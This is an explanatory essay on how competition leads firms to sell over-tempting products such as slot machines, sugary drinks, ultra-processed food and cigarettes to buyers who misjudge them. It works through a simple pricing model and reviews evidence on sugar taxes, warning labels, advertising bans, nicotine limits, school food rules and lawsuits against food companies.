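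In *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an extract from their book, Akerlof and Shiller say that managers who refuse to take advantage of customers tend to lose their jobs to people with fewer qualms, so the argument doesn't require managers to be wicked. Akerlof and Shiller describe themselves as admirers of free markets. Their example is the slot machine. In the 1890s, coin-operated machines sold chewing gum and chocolate. Within a few years, other machines offered gambling, and in 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that almost every Los Angeles saloon had at least one gambling machine.

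The historian David Courtwright uses the term *limbic capitalism* for a kind of business in which global industries encourage excessive consumption and addiction by targeting the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and motivation (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Age of Addiction*). Courtwright's *The Age of Addiction* (2019) names five drivers of mass addiction: accessibility, affordability, advertising, anonymity and anomie, a breakdown of social ties and norms.

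*Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, a reprinted book chapter, describes how a more profitable design spreads. In 1984 a Las Vegas casino, the Four Queens, installed slot machines run by microprocessors, which could offer larger jackpots. The new machines took in twice as much money as the old ones. Trade magazines reported the result, and over the next two decades digital gambling spread through the industry. In one Australian casino, 2.3% of loyalty-card holders provided 76% of slot-machine income. A manager at a slot-machine maker said its designers thought about beating the competition, not about addiction.

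Gambling fits Akerlof and Shiller's account well. But Courtwright chose to study industries that had succeeded in selling habits, so his history can't show how often firms leave a weakness unexploited.

### A market in which buyers misjudge

A simple example, in the notation from the first section, illustrates what competition does when buyers misjudge a product. Suppose a bun has x units of icing. The buyer acts on her response, r(x) = 10x − x², but the bun's true benefit to her is w(x) = 6x − x². Each unit of icing costs the bakery 2, and competition keeps the bun's price at cost, 2x.

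| Icing | Response r | True benefit w | Price | Apparent gain (r − price) | True gain (w − price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

The buyer looks for the largest apparent gain, 8x − x². Its slope is 8 − 2x, so it peaks at x = 4, and bakeries that offer any other amount lose her business. Her true gain, 4x − x², peaks at x = 2. The four-unit bun costs her twice as much as the two-unit bun would and gives her the same true benefit.

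A bakery that offered two units would have to cut its price by 4, and so give the bun away, to raise the apparent gain from 12 to 16.

Competition still helps this buyer by lowering the price to 8, but it doesn't change the recipe. A bakery with no rivals would also use four units of icing, because that amount maximizes the gap between what she will pay and what the bun costs to make. It could charge her up to 24, and at that price she would actually lose 16.

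If the government charges 4 per unit of icing, the buyer's apparent gain becomes 4x − x², and she chooses x = 2. She pays 12, of which 8 goes to the government, so she is better off only if the government returns the money or spends it on something she values. If it does, her true gain is 4.

Some buyers may judge buns correctly, by w. If icing carries no charge, they want two units of it and other buyers want four. If bakeries can open at no extra cost, some will sell one kind of bun and some the other, and only the buyers who misjudge will do badly. If a separate recipe has a large fixed cost, a small group of buyers who judge correctly may find nothing they like.

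The charge of 4 harms these careful buyers. Their gain from x buns becomes 6x − x² − 6x, or −x², so they stop buying buns and lose their earlier gain of 4. If half of all buyers are careful and the revenue is returned to buyers, the charge leaves the average true gain at 2. A charge of 2 raises it to 3, because careful buyers then choose one bun and the others choose three.

The model assumes that buyers misjudge buns and never learn, so it can't show that real buyers do. It does show that firms can compete fiercely on price and still sell the wrong recipe without deceiving anyone.

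### Eleven executives in Minneapolis

Firms could try to escape this pressure by changing their recipes together. On 8 April 1999, eleven heads of America's largest food companies met at Pillsbury's Minneapolis headquarters to discuss obesity. Moss reports that James Behnke, a Pillsbury executive, helped organize the meeting because he and some colleagues feared companies had gone too far.

Michael Mudd, a vice president at Kraft, compared the food industry's position to the tobacco industry's in a 114-slide presentation. He proposed that companies study the causes of overeating, use less salt, sugar and fat, perhaps under industry-wide limits, and adopt a code for marketing food, especially to children.

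Stephen Sanger, the head of General Mills, replied. His company's Yoplait yogurt, which had annual sales of over $500 million, contained twice as much sugar per serving as its marshmallow cereal, Lucky Charms. He said that General Mills already offered low-sugar and whole-grain products to people who wanted them, but that people mostly bought what tasted good. He would not change recipes that sold well, and he urged the others not to either. His reply effectively ended the meeting.

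Nobody wrote down what Sanger said, and he declined to be interviewed, so Moss relies on three people who were there. By their account, Sanger argued that customers were getting what they wanted, not that rivals would break an agreement. His argument amounts to saying that r and w are the same.

The meeting is therefore better evidence that the companies would not act together than of their reasons. Even if they had agreed, the agreement might have failed. In the bun model, if every existing bakery promised to use two units of icing, a newcomer could sell buns with four and take all the customers who judge by r. A legal limit on icing would apply to the newcomer as well.

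### When exposing a trick doesn't pay

Economists who study *behavioural industrial organization* look at how firms compete for customers who make mistakes. They have worked out when an honest firm will fail to win customers by telling them what its rivals are doing.

The best-known case comes from Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests who don't plan ahead spend another $20 on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost Hilton nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $80.

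A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and warns travellers about Hilton's prices. A traveller who hears the warning can still go to Hilton, take her own phone and avoid the car park. If she values the inconvenience at $10, her stay costs the equivalent of $90. Transparent's warning has shown her how to get a better deal from its competitor, so Transparent has no reason to advertise. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*.

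The result depends on how many guests are unaware of the extras. Their condition for hidden prices to survive is

share of unaware buyers > cost of avoiding the extra ÷ highest price for the extra

Here the right-hand side is 10 ÷ 20, or one half. If 60% of guests are unaware, Hilton earns an average of $12 per guest from extras and charges $88 for the room. An aware guest's stay then costs $98, less than at Transparent. If only 40% are unaware, the room costs $92 and an aware guest's stay costs $102, so Transparent could attract her.

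Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. That fits their account of cheap printers and expensive ink.

An over-iced bun is a different case, because a buyer who learns the truth gets no bargain by staying with the bakery that misled her. She would do better to switch, so an honest bakery can gain by telling her the truth. But it would have to convince her of something she can't easily check, and its rivals could copy the recipe once it had paid for the advertising.

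Other economists have studied buyers who misjudge their own future behaviour. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, used records of 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members on monthly contracts paid over $17 a visit on average, although they could have paid $10 a visit with a pass. They apparently expected to go more often than they did.

A market can help people who know they have such a weakness. Someone who expects to skip the gym may prefer to pay a large fee up front and little or nothing per visit, because that makes each visit easier to face, and a gym can profitably offer that deal. But the same contract attracts people who wrongly believe they will go every day.

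Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, calculates that a firm selling an addictive good makes the most profit from naive customers by charging a fixed fee, then selling the first units below cost and later units above cost. She calls this "bargain then rip-off". Customers who foresee how their tastes will change get a simpler contract, with a fee and a price per unit.

Hidden charges don't always leave customers worse off overall. In *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi start from a benchmark they call "safety in markets", in which competition returns hidden charges to customers through lower up-front prices. For example, Hilton's guests pay $80 up front and $20 in hidden charges for a stay that costs $100 to provide. This protection can fail when the up-front price can't fall any further. If a phone game is already free to download, its maker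 may keep what it earns from players who spend more than they intended.

Even when the benchmark holds, it protects buyers only from overpaying. In the bun model, competition brings the price down to cost, but the buyer still gets twice as much icing as is best for her.

### Buyers who plan, learn or choose something better

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction challenges the idea that addicts misjudge at all. In their 1988 model, a person's wellbeing each year depends on how much they consume now, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S, which grows with use and partly wears off:

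next year's S = (1 − d)S + c

Here d is the share of the stock that wears off in a year. A larger stock of past smoking, for instance, harms the smoker's health but makes the next cigarette more valuable to them. People in the model know all this. Each year they choose c to maximize their lifetime wellbeing, giving less weight to later years. Some become addicted and would make the same choices again.

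If the theory of rational addiction is right, smokers should cut down when a government announces a future tax rise, because smoking now makes later cigarettes harder to give up. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) and found that American smokers did cut down before announced taxes took effect.

But Gruber and Kőszegi also showed that smokers who plan ahead but repeatedly give too much weight to the present would react in much the same way. A tax could make those smokers better off by their own standards, whereas it would only burden the smokers in Becker and Murphy's model. The finding is good evidence that smokers think about the future, but it doesn't show that they smoke the amount they would like to.

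Buyers may also learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which bank customers paid fewer extra fees the longer they had held their accounts. The two economists expect learning to make particular tricks less effective over time, though new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees.

The economist Arnold Kling thinks Akerlof and Shiller underestimate such corrections. In *Phools and Their Money*, he recalls the spam emails of the 1990s offering penis enlargement. Some people must have bought the products, but most ignored the emails, and spam filters later blocked them. He argues that competition, social norms and regulation mostly allow decent firms to survive. He also complains that Akerlof and Shiller don't say which markets are most prone to phishing.

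The cases in earlier sections suggest that the answer depends partly on reputation, which disciplines firms much less when harm comes slowly or buyers don't connect it with the product. A bank customer sees a fee within weeks and knows who charged it, but someone who gains a kilogram a year can't tell which biscuits were responsible. Many pug owners think their dog's laboured breathing is normal.

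As the two-group model predicts, companies make products for careful buyers, including low-sugar cereals and extra-light versions of many foods. But people can choose such products only if they can recognize them. A yogurt with a wholesome image may attract shoppers trying to avoid sugar, even if it contains more sugar than a sweet cereal.

### Cheaper cooking

People may also eat more because food has become easier to prepare. David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro made this case in *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003). Factories can now cook and preserve food in bulk, so households spend much less time preparing it. French fries are their example. Peeling, cutting and frying potatoes at home takes a lot of work, but a restaurant can buy fries frozen and reheat them in minutes. Americans' potato consumption rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1995, almost entirely because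 they ate more fries and crisps.

The researchers also found that most of the rise in calories came from people eating more often, particularly snacks, and not from larger dinners. That fits a fall in preparation time, since people are more likely to have a snack when they can open a packet instead of cooking for half an hour.

Suppose the cost of icing in the bun model falls from 2 to 1 per unit. Careful buyers now choose 2.5 units instead of 2, and their true gain rises from 4 to 6.25. Buyers who misjudge choose 4.5 units instead of 4, and their true gain rises from 0 to 2.25. Both groups eat more icing and are better off, so a rise in consumption alone doesn't show that firms have exploited anyone.

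Both explanations can be true. Cheap preparation let companies sell fries everywhere, and they then competed to make the most appealing ones. Similarly, the tobacco companies can't be the whole reason for hyper-palatable food, because by 2018 brands they had never owned were just as likely to meet Fazzino's thresholds.

### When a drug changes the appetite

GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone. They give economists an unusual test, because they change how buyers respond to food while shops still sell the same products.

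Sylvia Hristakeva, Jura Liaukonyte and Leo Feler studied purchases by households in which someone started taking one of these drugs between January 2023 and July 2024. CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games* reports that they matched 2,602 of these households with 2,602 similar ones in which no one had started, and compared how spending changed. The study appeared online in December 2025.

Within six months, households with a GLP-1 user were spending 5.3% less on groceries, and the higher-income ones over 8% less, according to All Ag News' *GLP-1 Drugs Begin Reshaping U.S. Food Spending*. Spending fell most on calorie-dense foods. Spending at fast-food restaurants, coffee shops and similar places fell by about 8%, according to a Cornell University announcement quoted in skybrian's *US households using Ozempic spend less on groceries* (2026).

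Spending on yogurt may have risen, but the estimate is also consistent with no change. The estimate for alcohol is consistent with no change too. Hristakeva told Just Drinks that it was a 1.4% fall, with a confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 2.4% rise.

These figures cover whole households, so they understate how much the users themselves changed. If the user accounts for 40% of a household's grocery spending and nobody else changes, a 5.3% fall in the household's spending means that person's spending fell by about 13%. But someone who starts a weight-loss drug has often decided to eat differently anyway, and matching households on past purchases can't fully remove the effect of that decision.

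The reduction lasted at least a year among people who stayed on the drug, although it became smaller. Gizmodo's *Ozempic Is Quietly Reshaping Our Shopping Habits* reports that it seemed to last only while people took the drug. This suggests that appetite had been driving some of their purchases, since a change of mind about food would probably have continued after they stopped taking the drug.

Food companies have begun adapting to the changed appetites of people who take GLP-1 drugs. MediaPost's *GLP-1 Meds Reduce Grocery Spending By 6%* names Nestlé as one of many companies targeting these users. Nestlé sells a range of frozen meals for them with small portions and added protein. In January 2025, Conagra began labelling some of its Healthy Choice meals "GLP-1 friendly". Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in New Atlas expect restaurant chains to adapt over time but say the chains' sales could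 fall in the medium term.

In the bun model, suppose a drug lowers r to 7x − x² and leaves w unchanged. Buyers then choose 2.5 units of icing instead of 4, and bakeries that want their business switch to that recipe. The buyers' true gain rises from 0 to 3.75. The same competition now leads to a recipe much closer to the best one, although no bakery has become more ethical.

The drugs are also evidence against the claim that markets only exploit weaknesses, because their makers earn large profits from helping people resist food. But customers have to keep paying for the drugs to keep the benefit, and food companies could test recipes on users to find out what still tempts them.

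### Who decides what is good for the buyer?

All these arguments depend on w, and economists disagree about how to measure it. On the *revealed preference* view, people's choices show what makes them better off. If so, r and w are the same, four units of icing are best for the buyer, and a charge on icing harms her. This standard keeps officials from imposing their own tastes, but it can't be used to identify mistakes, because anything a person buys counts as good for them.

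Akerlof and Shiller reject revealed preference and propose looking for outcomes that "no one could possibly want", such as lung cancer or obesity. This test works poorly on its own, because people accept risks of things they don't want. Nobody wants a car crash, but many people reasonably choose to drive. A smoker's cancer shows a mistake only if the smoker would have refused the risk had they understood it and been able to stop.

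Akerlof and Shiller's opening example shows how hard it is to identify exploitation. Cinnabon sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where passers-by can smell them. Kling answers that everyone knows the rolls aren't health food, that most people walk past, and that one person's disgust at another's fatty food proves nothing. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books suggests that many travellers sincerely enjoy them.

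Governments often use health as the standard because doctors can measure weight and blood pressure. Health is useful evidence of what is good for a person, but it is a poor definition because it leaves out pleasure, convenience and the company of friends at a meal. If health were the only standard, for example, the best bun would probably have no icing, even for someone who enjoys it.

A third standard is *considered preference*, what people would choose if they were well informed, calm and familiar with the results. This is closest to what w has meant since the first section. Researchers can look for evidence of it in the choices people make in advance, the purchases they later regret, and what they pay to limit themselves. Someone who pays for a drug to reduce their appetite provides such evidence, although they may mainly want to lose weight or treat diabetes.

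Considered preferences can mislead too. A woman may say she should never eat cake because magazines have told her so, and then thoroughly enjoy some at her daughter's birthday party. Her judgement the day before the party isn't obviously better than her judgement at the table.

Akerlof and Shiller describe Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk in Las Vegas whom the anthropologist Natasha Schüll met at Gamblers Anonymous. Mollie expected to lose whenever she played the slot machines and was trying to stop, but she kept playing until her money was gone. The machines were clearly harming her by her own standard. There is no such evidence of harm for a traveller who buys a cinnamon roll twice a year and never regrets it. A charge on both slot machines and cinnamon rolls might help people like Mollie, but it would take money or pleasure from the traveller.

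## Which rules on products built for appetite work?

The charge on icing in the previous section works because the model's government knows exactly how much buyers misjudge. Real governments don't, so they act on things they can measure, such as the grams of sugar in a litre of lemonade. They can tax a product, make firms label it, restrict where firms advertise or sell it, or limit what it contains. Firms adapt, often by moving just below whatever threshold the government sets.

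### A tax with steps

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, in force since April 2018, is a tax on firms that make or import soft drinks with added sugar. The rate depends on how sugary the drink is. These were the rates in March 2026, with further yearly rises planned:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Tax per litre |
|---|---|
| Under 5 g | None |
| 5 g to under 8 g | 19.4p |
| 8 g or more | 25.9p |

A company whose lemonade has 10 g of sugar per 100 ml pays a levy of 25.9p a litre. It saves nothing by cutting the sugar to 8.5 g, saves 6.5p a litre by cutting it to 7.9 g, and pays no levy at 4.9 g. The government announced the levy two years before it began, and many companies used the time to change their recipes.

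According to *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, a report by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the levy reduced the calories people bought in soft drinks by about 18 per person per day, or about 4.5 g of sugar. Around 80% of the fall came from reformulation, so most of the benefit went to people who kept buying the same drinks.

Using dietary surveys, Nina Rogers and colleagues also found that a year after the levy began, daily sugar intake was 4.8 g lower in children and 10.9 g lower in adults than expected from earlier trends. Soft drinks accounted for only about half of the adults' reduction, so something else was probably changing too.

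The evidence on obesity is less consistent. In 2023 Rogers and colleagues reported that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 in England was 1.6 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 8%. They found no such fall in boys of that age or in children aged 4 and 5. The difference between girls and boys is hard to explain, because boys drink sugary drinks too. The study also had no untaxed group of children for comparison.

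Many companies stopped just below the 5 g line. Drinks with 4.5 to 5 g of sugar per 100 ml made up 2% of the litres people bought to take home before the levy and an average of 10% afterwards. The government now plans to lower the threshold to 4.5 g in January 2028 and to tax sweetened milk drinks, which had been exempt. It had first proposed a threshold of 4 g, according to Scottish Local Retailer's *Soft Drinks sugar tax to be extended*, and a start date of April 2027. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* says officials delayed the start partly because the industry said reformulation would take longer.

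The IFS expects these changes to save only 0.3 kcal per person a day, partly because companies can avoid the tax with a small change to the recipe. Such a change can remove less sugar than a price rise that leads some customers to switch to diet drinks. Suppose a company sells 100 litres of a drink with 4.9 g of sugar per 100 ml. Cutting that to 4.4 g removes 500 g of sugar in total. If the company instead kept the recipe and raised the price, and customers replaced 11 of the 100 litres with a diet drink, that would remove 539 g.

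The planned reform also leaves the top rate unchanged, which makes the sweetest drinks cheaper relative to the newly taxed ones. The IFS calculates that raising the top rate by about 7p a litre would cut average sugar intake by as much as the planned reform, but would cut it by 50% more in the households that consume the most.

### Mexico's tax by volume

Mexico's tax on drinks with added sugar began in 2014 at one peso a litre, and the rate doesn't depend on how much sugar a drink contains. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues found that purchases of taxed drinks were 5.5% below the expected level in the first year and 9.7% below it in the second. They estimated the expected levels from earlier trends because the tax took effect across the whole country at once, which left no untaxed region for comparison.

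A company that halves the sugar in its cola pays the same Mexican tax as before, so the tax works mainly by raising the price. A recipe change lowers the tax only if it removes all the added sugar. South Africa uses a third design and charges for each gram of sugar above 4 g per 100 ml. Each gram removed down to that threshold saves money, so the tax gives companies no reason to stop at a higher sugar level.

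In January 2026 Mexico raised its tax on sugary drinks from about 1.65 to 3.08 pesos a litre and began taxing drinks with low-calorie sweeteners at 1.50 pesos a litre. The higher rate gives people more reason to drink water. But a company that replaces sugar with sweetener now saves 1.58 pesos a litre in tax, slightly less than before the increase.

### Chile's warning labels

Unlike a tax, a label can change what someone buys only by changing what they believe or notice. In June 2016 Chile began requiring black octagonal labels on the front of packaged foods high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food were 22.5 g of sugar and 350 kcal per 100 g, and Chile tightened them in 2018 and 2019.

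*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal, where about 60% of products got at least one label. It used purchase records for 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. The researchers also surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to find out what people believe about unlabelled cereals.

Labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in sugar and calories lost 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled cereals, and the loss lasted. Those that people already thought were high in either lost few sales, and only for a while. This suggests that a label on a chocolate bar would do little, since few buyers think chocolate is healthy.

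Manufacturers reformulated many cereals to just below the limits. Across the market, this lowered sugar concentration by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. Unlabelled cereals also became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones, so some of the benefit went to the companies.

To separate these effects, Barahona and colleagues built a model of shoppers and manufacturers and added the companies' responses one at a time. With recipes and prices fixed, the labels gave shoppers a benefit worth 1.1% of their cereal spending. Letting companies change their prices reduced that gain by 7%. Letting them change their recipes as well raised it to 1.8%. The labels therefore helped even shoppers who never looked at them, as long as they bought a reformulated cereal.

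Governments can plan for this response when they set the limit. A limit chosen only to inform shoppers should divide products so that the label gives as much information as possible about each one. Barahona and colleagues calculate that a stricter limit, which gives companies more reason to reformulate, would reduce sugar intake by a further 38% and raise shoppers' gain by 20%. If the limit is too strict, though, companies that can't avoid the label have no reason to reformulate.

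Cereal is an unusually favourable case, because people misjudge it so badly. *Food Labeling Policies*, a broader study by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, estimates that new choices and new recipes together lowered sugar intake by 9% and calorie intake by 6% across many kinds of food. Reformulation varied widely between categories, which is consistent with differences in its cost. Some manufacturers replaced sugar with low-calorie sweeteners, which avoid the sugar label but keep the food sweet.

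### Keeping advertisements away from children

Chile's law also banned advertising labelled foods to children under 14. Francesca Dillman Carpentier and colleagues estimated that young children's exposure to television advertisements for such foods fell by 44% after the first stage, and teenagers' by 58%. In 2018 the government banned all television advertisements for these foods between 6 am and 10 pm.

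The rule also covered packaging. Fernanda Mediano Stoltze and colleagues found that the share of high-sugar or high-calorie cereals with cartoon characters or other appeals to children on the box fell from 43% to 15%. A cereal that stayed under the limits could keep its mascot, so companies with a popular character had an extra reason to change the recipe.

Since 5 January 2026, Britain has banned companies from advertising "less healthy" food and drink on television between 5.30 am and 9 pm, and from paying to advertise it online at any hour. A product counts as less healthy if it belongs to one of 13 categories, such as crisps or soft drinks, and fails a nutrient-scoring test.

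Companies still have several ways to reach children. They can advertise a brand as long as the advertisement shows no identifiable less healthy product, so a burger chain can use its logo and jingle if it doesn't show a burger. The logo alone may be enough to make children want the food if they already know what the chain sells. Companies can also advertise on billboards, radio and their own websites, and those with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.

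The rules are too recent to have had a measurable effect on children's weight. Perhaps the best British evidence comes from a 2019 ban on advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar across London's public transport. Amy Yau and colleagues compared households in London and northern England and estimated that the ban reduced London households' purchases of these foods by about 1,000 calories a week each, or 6.7%. That is a large effect for a ban limited to transport advertising, and other differences between the regions may account for part of it.

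### Taking the nicotine out

None of these rules forces a company to change its product, but the FDA proposed one in January 2025 that would. It would limit cigarettes and most other smoked tobacco to 0.7 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco. American cigarettes average about 17 mg per gram, so manufacturers would have to remove about 96% of the nicotine.

Smokers could hardly compensate for the proposed nicotine limit as they did with "light" cigarettes, because a cigarette with 0.7 g of tobacco would contain only about 0.5 mg of nicotine. If they absorbed about a tenth of that, as they do from ordinary cigarettes, they would get 0.05 mg from each and need 20 to 30 to match one ordinary cigarette.

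Eric Donny and colleagues (2015) gave free cigarettes for six weeks to 840 smokers who had no plans to quit. They randomly assigned each smoker to a nicotine level or to their usual brand. By the end, people given cigarettes with 0.4 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco were smoking 14.9 a day, compared with 21.3 for people given otherwise similar cigarettes of ordinary strength. The group at 5.2 mg per gram smoked about as much as the ordinary-strength group, so a modest cut may achieve little.

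Dorothy Hatsukami and colleagues (2018) then ran a 20-week trial with 1,250 smokers. One group switched immediately to cigarettes with 0.4 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco, a second reduced to that level in monthly steps, and a third stayed at ordinary strength. The group that switched immediately took in less carbon monoxide and fewer toxic chemicals than either other group. But more of them dropped out, and many secretly smoked ordinary cigarettes.

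Because of that cheating, the trials probably understate what very low nicotine does to someone who smokes nothing else. They also show that many smokers would look for nicotine elsewhere. Under a national limit, they would have to get it from smuggled cigarettes or from products the rule leaves out, such as vapes. If most smokers moved to vapes, the rule could reduce smoking without ending their addiction. Companies might also use chemicals that resemble nicotine but fall outside its legal definition.

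The FDA's model, which relies partly on experts' guesses about how smokers would respond, predicts that nearly 13 million Americans would stop smoking cigarettes within a year. The agency took public comments until September 2025. Manufacturers would have two years to comply after a final rule, so no American cigarette had to meet the limit in 2026. New Zealand passed a similar limit in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

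### What schools may serve

Nobody has found an ingredient in food that a government could cap in the same way. In slides for The Milbank Quarterly's *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026), Gearhardt proposes a combination of measures, including taxes, warning labels and removing ultra-processed food from schools. American states have moved fastest on schools, where officials already decide what food to buy.

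A 2025 Arizona law bars schools from serving food with any of 11 additives, mostly dyes, starting in the 2026–27 school year. California's 2025 law goes further but has a longer timeline. Its test combines listed additives with limits on saturated fat, sodium and added sugar. State officials have until 2028 to decide which ultra-processed foods are "of concern". Schools must start phasing those out in 2029, and the full ban takes effect in 2035.

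The two laws will probably affect recipes differently. A manufacturer can comply with Arizona's law by replacing a synthetic dye with beetroot juice, without changing the food's sugar, fat or texture. California's test could require it to reduce the sugar or salt.

Neither law has been in force long enough to judge, but an earlier federal reform gives some reason for hope. From 2012, American schools had to serve more fruit, vegetables and whole grains and less salt. Erica Kenney and colleagues (2020) found no change in the obesity trend among children overall. Among children in poverty, who eat more school meals, they estimated that obesity would have been 47% more common in 2018 without the reform. The effect is more believable because it appeared in the group that ate more of the meals, but the researchers had no schools without the new standards to compare.

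Snack companies responded to federal school standards by making versions of their products that met them, such as reduced-fat Doritos, while still selling the ordinary recipes in shops. Children eat a healthier snack at school as a result, but its packet also advertises the ordinary version.

On 2 December 2026 the federal government published its first draft definition of ultra-processed food. Food Processing's *USDA Unveils Proposed Definition for Ultraprocessed Foods, New Child Nutrition Requirements* describes two tests. A food meets the first if it contains a certified colour or a sweetener with few or no calories. The second covers chemical preservatives and certain ingredients that add sweetness, flavour or texture, with exceptions for infant formula and foods that meet the FDA's "healthy" standard.

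A company can avoid Britain's sugar levy by replacing sugar with sucralose, but the sucralose would make the drink ultra-processed under the draft American definition. HealthDay's *Ultra-Processed Food Gets An Official Definition* (2026) reports that American officials also proposed school-meal rules requiring less added sugar, more whole grains and fewer sweeteners, at a cost of $4 billion to $8 billion over five years. Both proposals were open for public comment for 30 days, and officials warned states against writing the draft definition into law.

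### Suing the manufacturers

Lawsuits can change products without a new rule if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. The model is the American lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s, which ended in a settlement of more than $200 billion. Cigarette makers raised their prices to cover it, so the settlement worked partly as a tax. They also accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters.

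In December 2024 Bryce Martinez sued 11 food companies in a Philadelphia court. Doctors had diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16. He alleged that the companies had used the tobacco industry's methods to make addictive food and market it to children.

In *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz Company, Inc* (2025), the federal judge Mia Perez wrote that she was "deeply concerned" about how companies create and market ultra-processed food, but she dismissed the case because Martinez had listed over 100 brands without saying which products he ate, how much or when. One of those brands, Old El Paso, has at least 111 products, including plain refried beans.

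His lawyers submitted a new 437-page complaint that named 179 products. On 30 June 2026, Perez refused to accept it. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026), in *UPF Litigation Update*, explain that she applied the "but-for" test, under which he had to show that he would not have become ill if one of the products or companies were taken away, and he had not shown this.

This test is very hard to pass when harm builds up from many sources. If the whole diet did cause his diabetes and each of the 179 products contributed equally, each would account for about 0.6% of the harm, and removing any one of them would almost certainly not have prevented the disease. Every company could win its case even though their products together had made him ill. Courts sometimes avoid this problem by dividing liability according to market share, but Perez held that this works only for products that are equally harmful in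 the same way, unlike a breakfast cereal and a frozen pizza.

Agneshwar and Wiesner think patients who sue many companies at once probably can't overcome this problem. They have an interest in this view because they defend companies in product-liability cases, but the ruling's reasoning supports it. Martinez has appealed. Similar suits are pending in several other states. Legal Newsline's *What's next after the first major UPF lawsuit was tossed* reports that insurers are refusing to pay General Mills's costs in at least seven cases, so the suits can cost companies money even if no court rules against them.

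In a suit filed in December 2025, San Francisco accuses the companies of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. This avoids the question of what made one person ill. Ludwig quotes the city's claim that the companies acted "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts and processes." The city also relies on a Kraft executive's 1999 warning about the cost of obesity, apparently the one Mudd gave in Minneapolis.

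The city wants penalties, money for health costs and changes to marketing. The Consumer Brands Association, which represents food companies, replies that a company following federal safety and labelling rules can't be a public nuisance (The National Law Review, *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond*, 2026). The companies moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to the state court on 23 April 2026. In August a judge refused to make the companies pay the city's costs for that dispute. Neither ruling decided whether the companies did anything wrong.

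### Who pays, who decides and what counts

Critics say that taxes on food and drink fall hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on these products. This objection is fair for a tax like Mexico's, which a company can't avoid by cutting some of the sugar, but weaker for a stepped tax, because buyers of a reformulated drink pay nothing extra. The IFS expects the 2028 changes in Britain to cost the average household less than 2p a week. Poorer families may also gain more in health. In Rogers's study, obesity fell most among girls from the most deprived areas. Governments that worry about fairness can also use labels. Barahona and colleagues find that well-chosen labels and sugar taxes benefit shoppers about equally overall, but that labels do relatively more for the poor.

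A second objection is that the government should not overrule what adults choose to eat. The IFS accepts part of this. Like the charge on icing, a levy harms buyers who already understand the risks, and they also lose if the company makes their cola less sweet. The case for a tax depends on how many buyers don't understand the risks. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimated in 2019 that American households would buy 38 to 48% fewer sugary drinks if they had dieticians' knowledge of nutrition and perfect self-control. This estimate may be too high, since people who know a lot about nutrition may also care more about it. The argument for intervening is stronger for children, who can't be expected to weigh up an illness they might get at 50.

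Some rules are paternalistic towards only one group. The US government had let states stop people from buying sweets and sugary drinks with food aid, and 23 states had such limits or planned them. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the government could not allow these limits, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026). The limits applied to poor shoppers and didn't change the product or anyone else's choice of it, whereas a levy on manufacturers treats all buyers of a drink alike.

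The third objection, that nobody can say exactly what ultra-processed food is, is the strongest. The National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Litigation* describes a study in which nutrition specialists sorted foods by the NOVA system and often disagreed, even when they were given the ingredients. It also cites a review of 45 pooled analyses that linked such foods to 32 measures of poor health. The reviewers rated 41 of the 45 analyses as low or very low quality and none as high quality.

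Ludwig adds that a rule based on NOVA would let companies use any amount of sugar, refined flour and salt, while discouraging them from adding fibre or protein. He points out that American officials have chosen the wrong target before. In 1990 they asked companies to make at least 5,000 processed foods with less fat. Companies did, and replaced much of the fat with starch and sugar.

Governments can often avoid having to define "ultra-processed" by regulating something they can measure. Britain, for example, could tax the sugar in lemonade without deciding whether lemonade is ultra-processed. But the measure still has to track something that makes people overeat. Chile's limit on calories per 100 g comes closest to energy density, which the feeding trials suggest is a main reason people overeat. Those trials did not point to the dyes that Arizona has removed from its schools.

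### Changing the product or warning the buyer

Britain's sugar levy and Chile's warning labels changed recipes because companies could gain by getting below a threshold without losing customers. A nicotine limit would require manufacturers to change cigarettes, and school standards change what schools serve. These rules help people who never read labels and don't want to resist the products.

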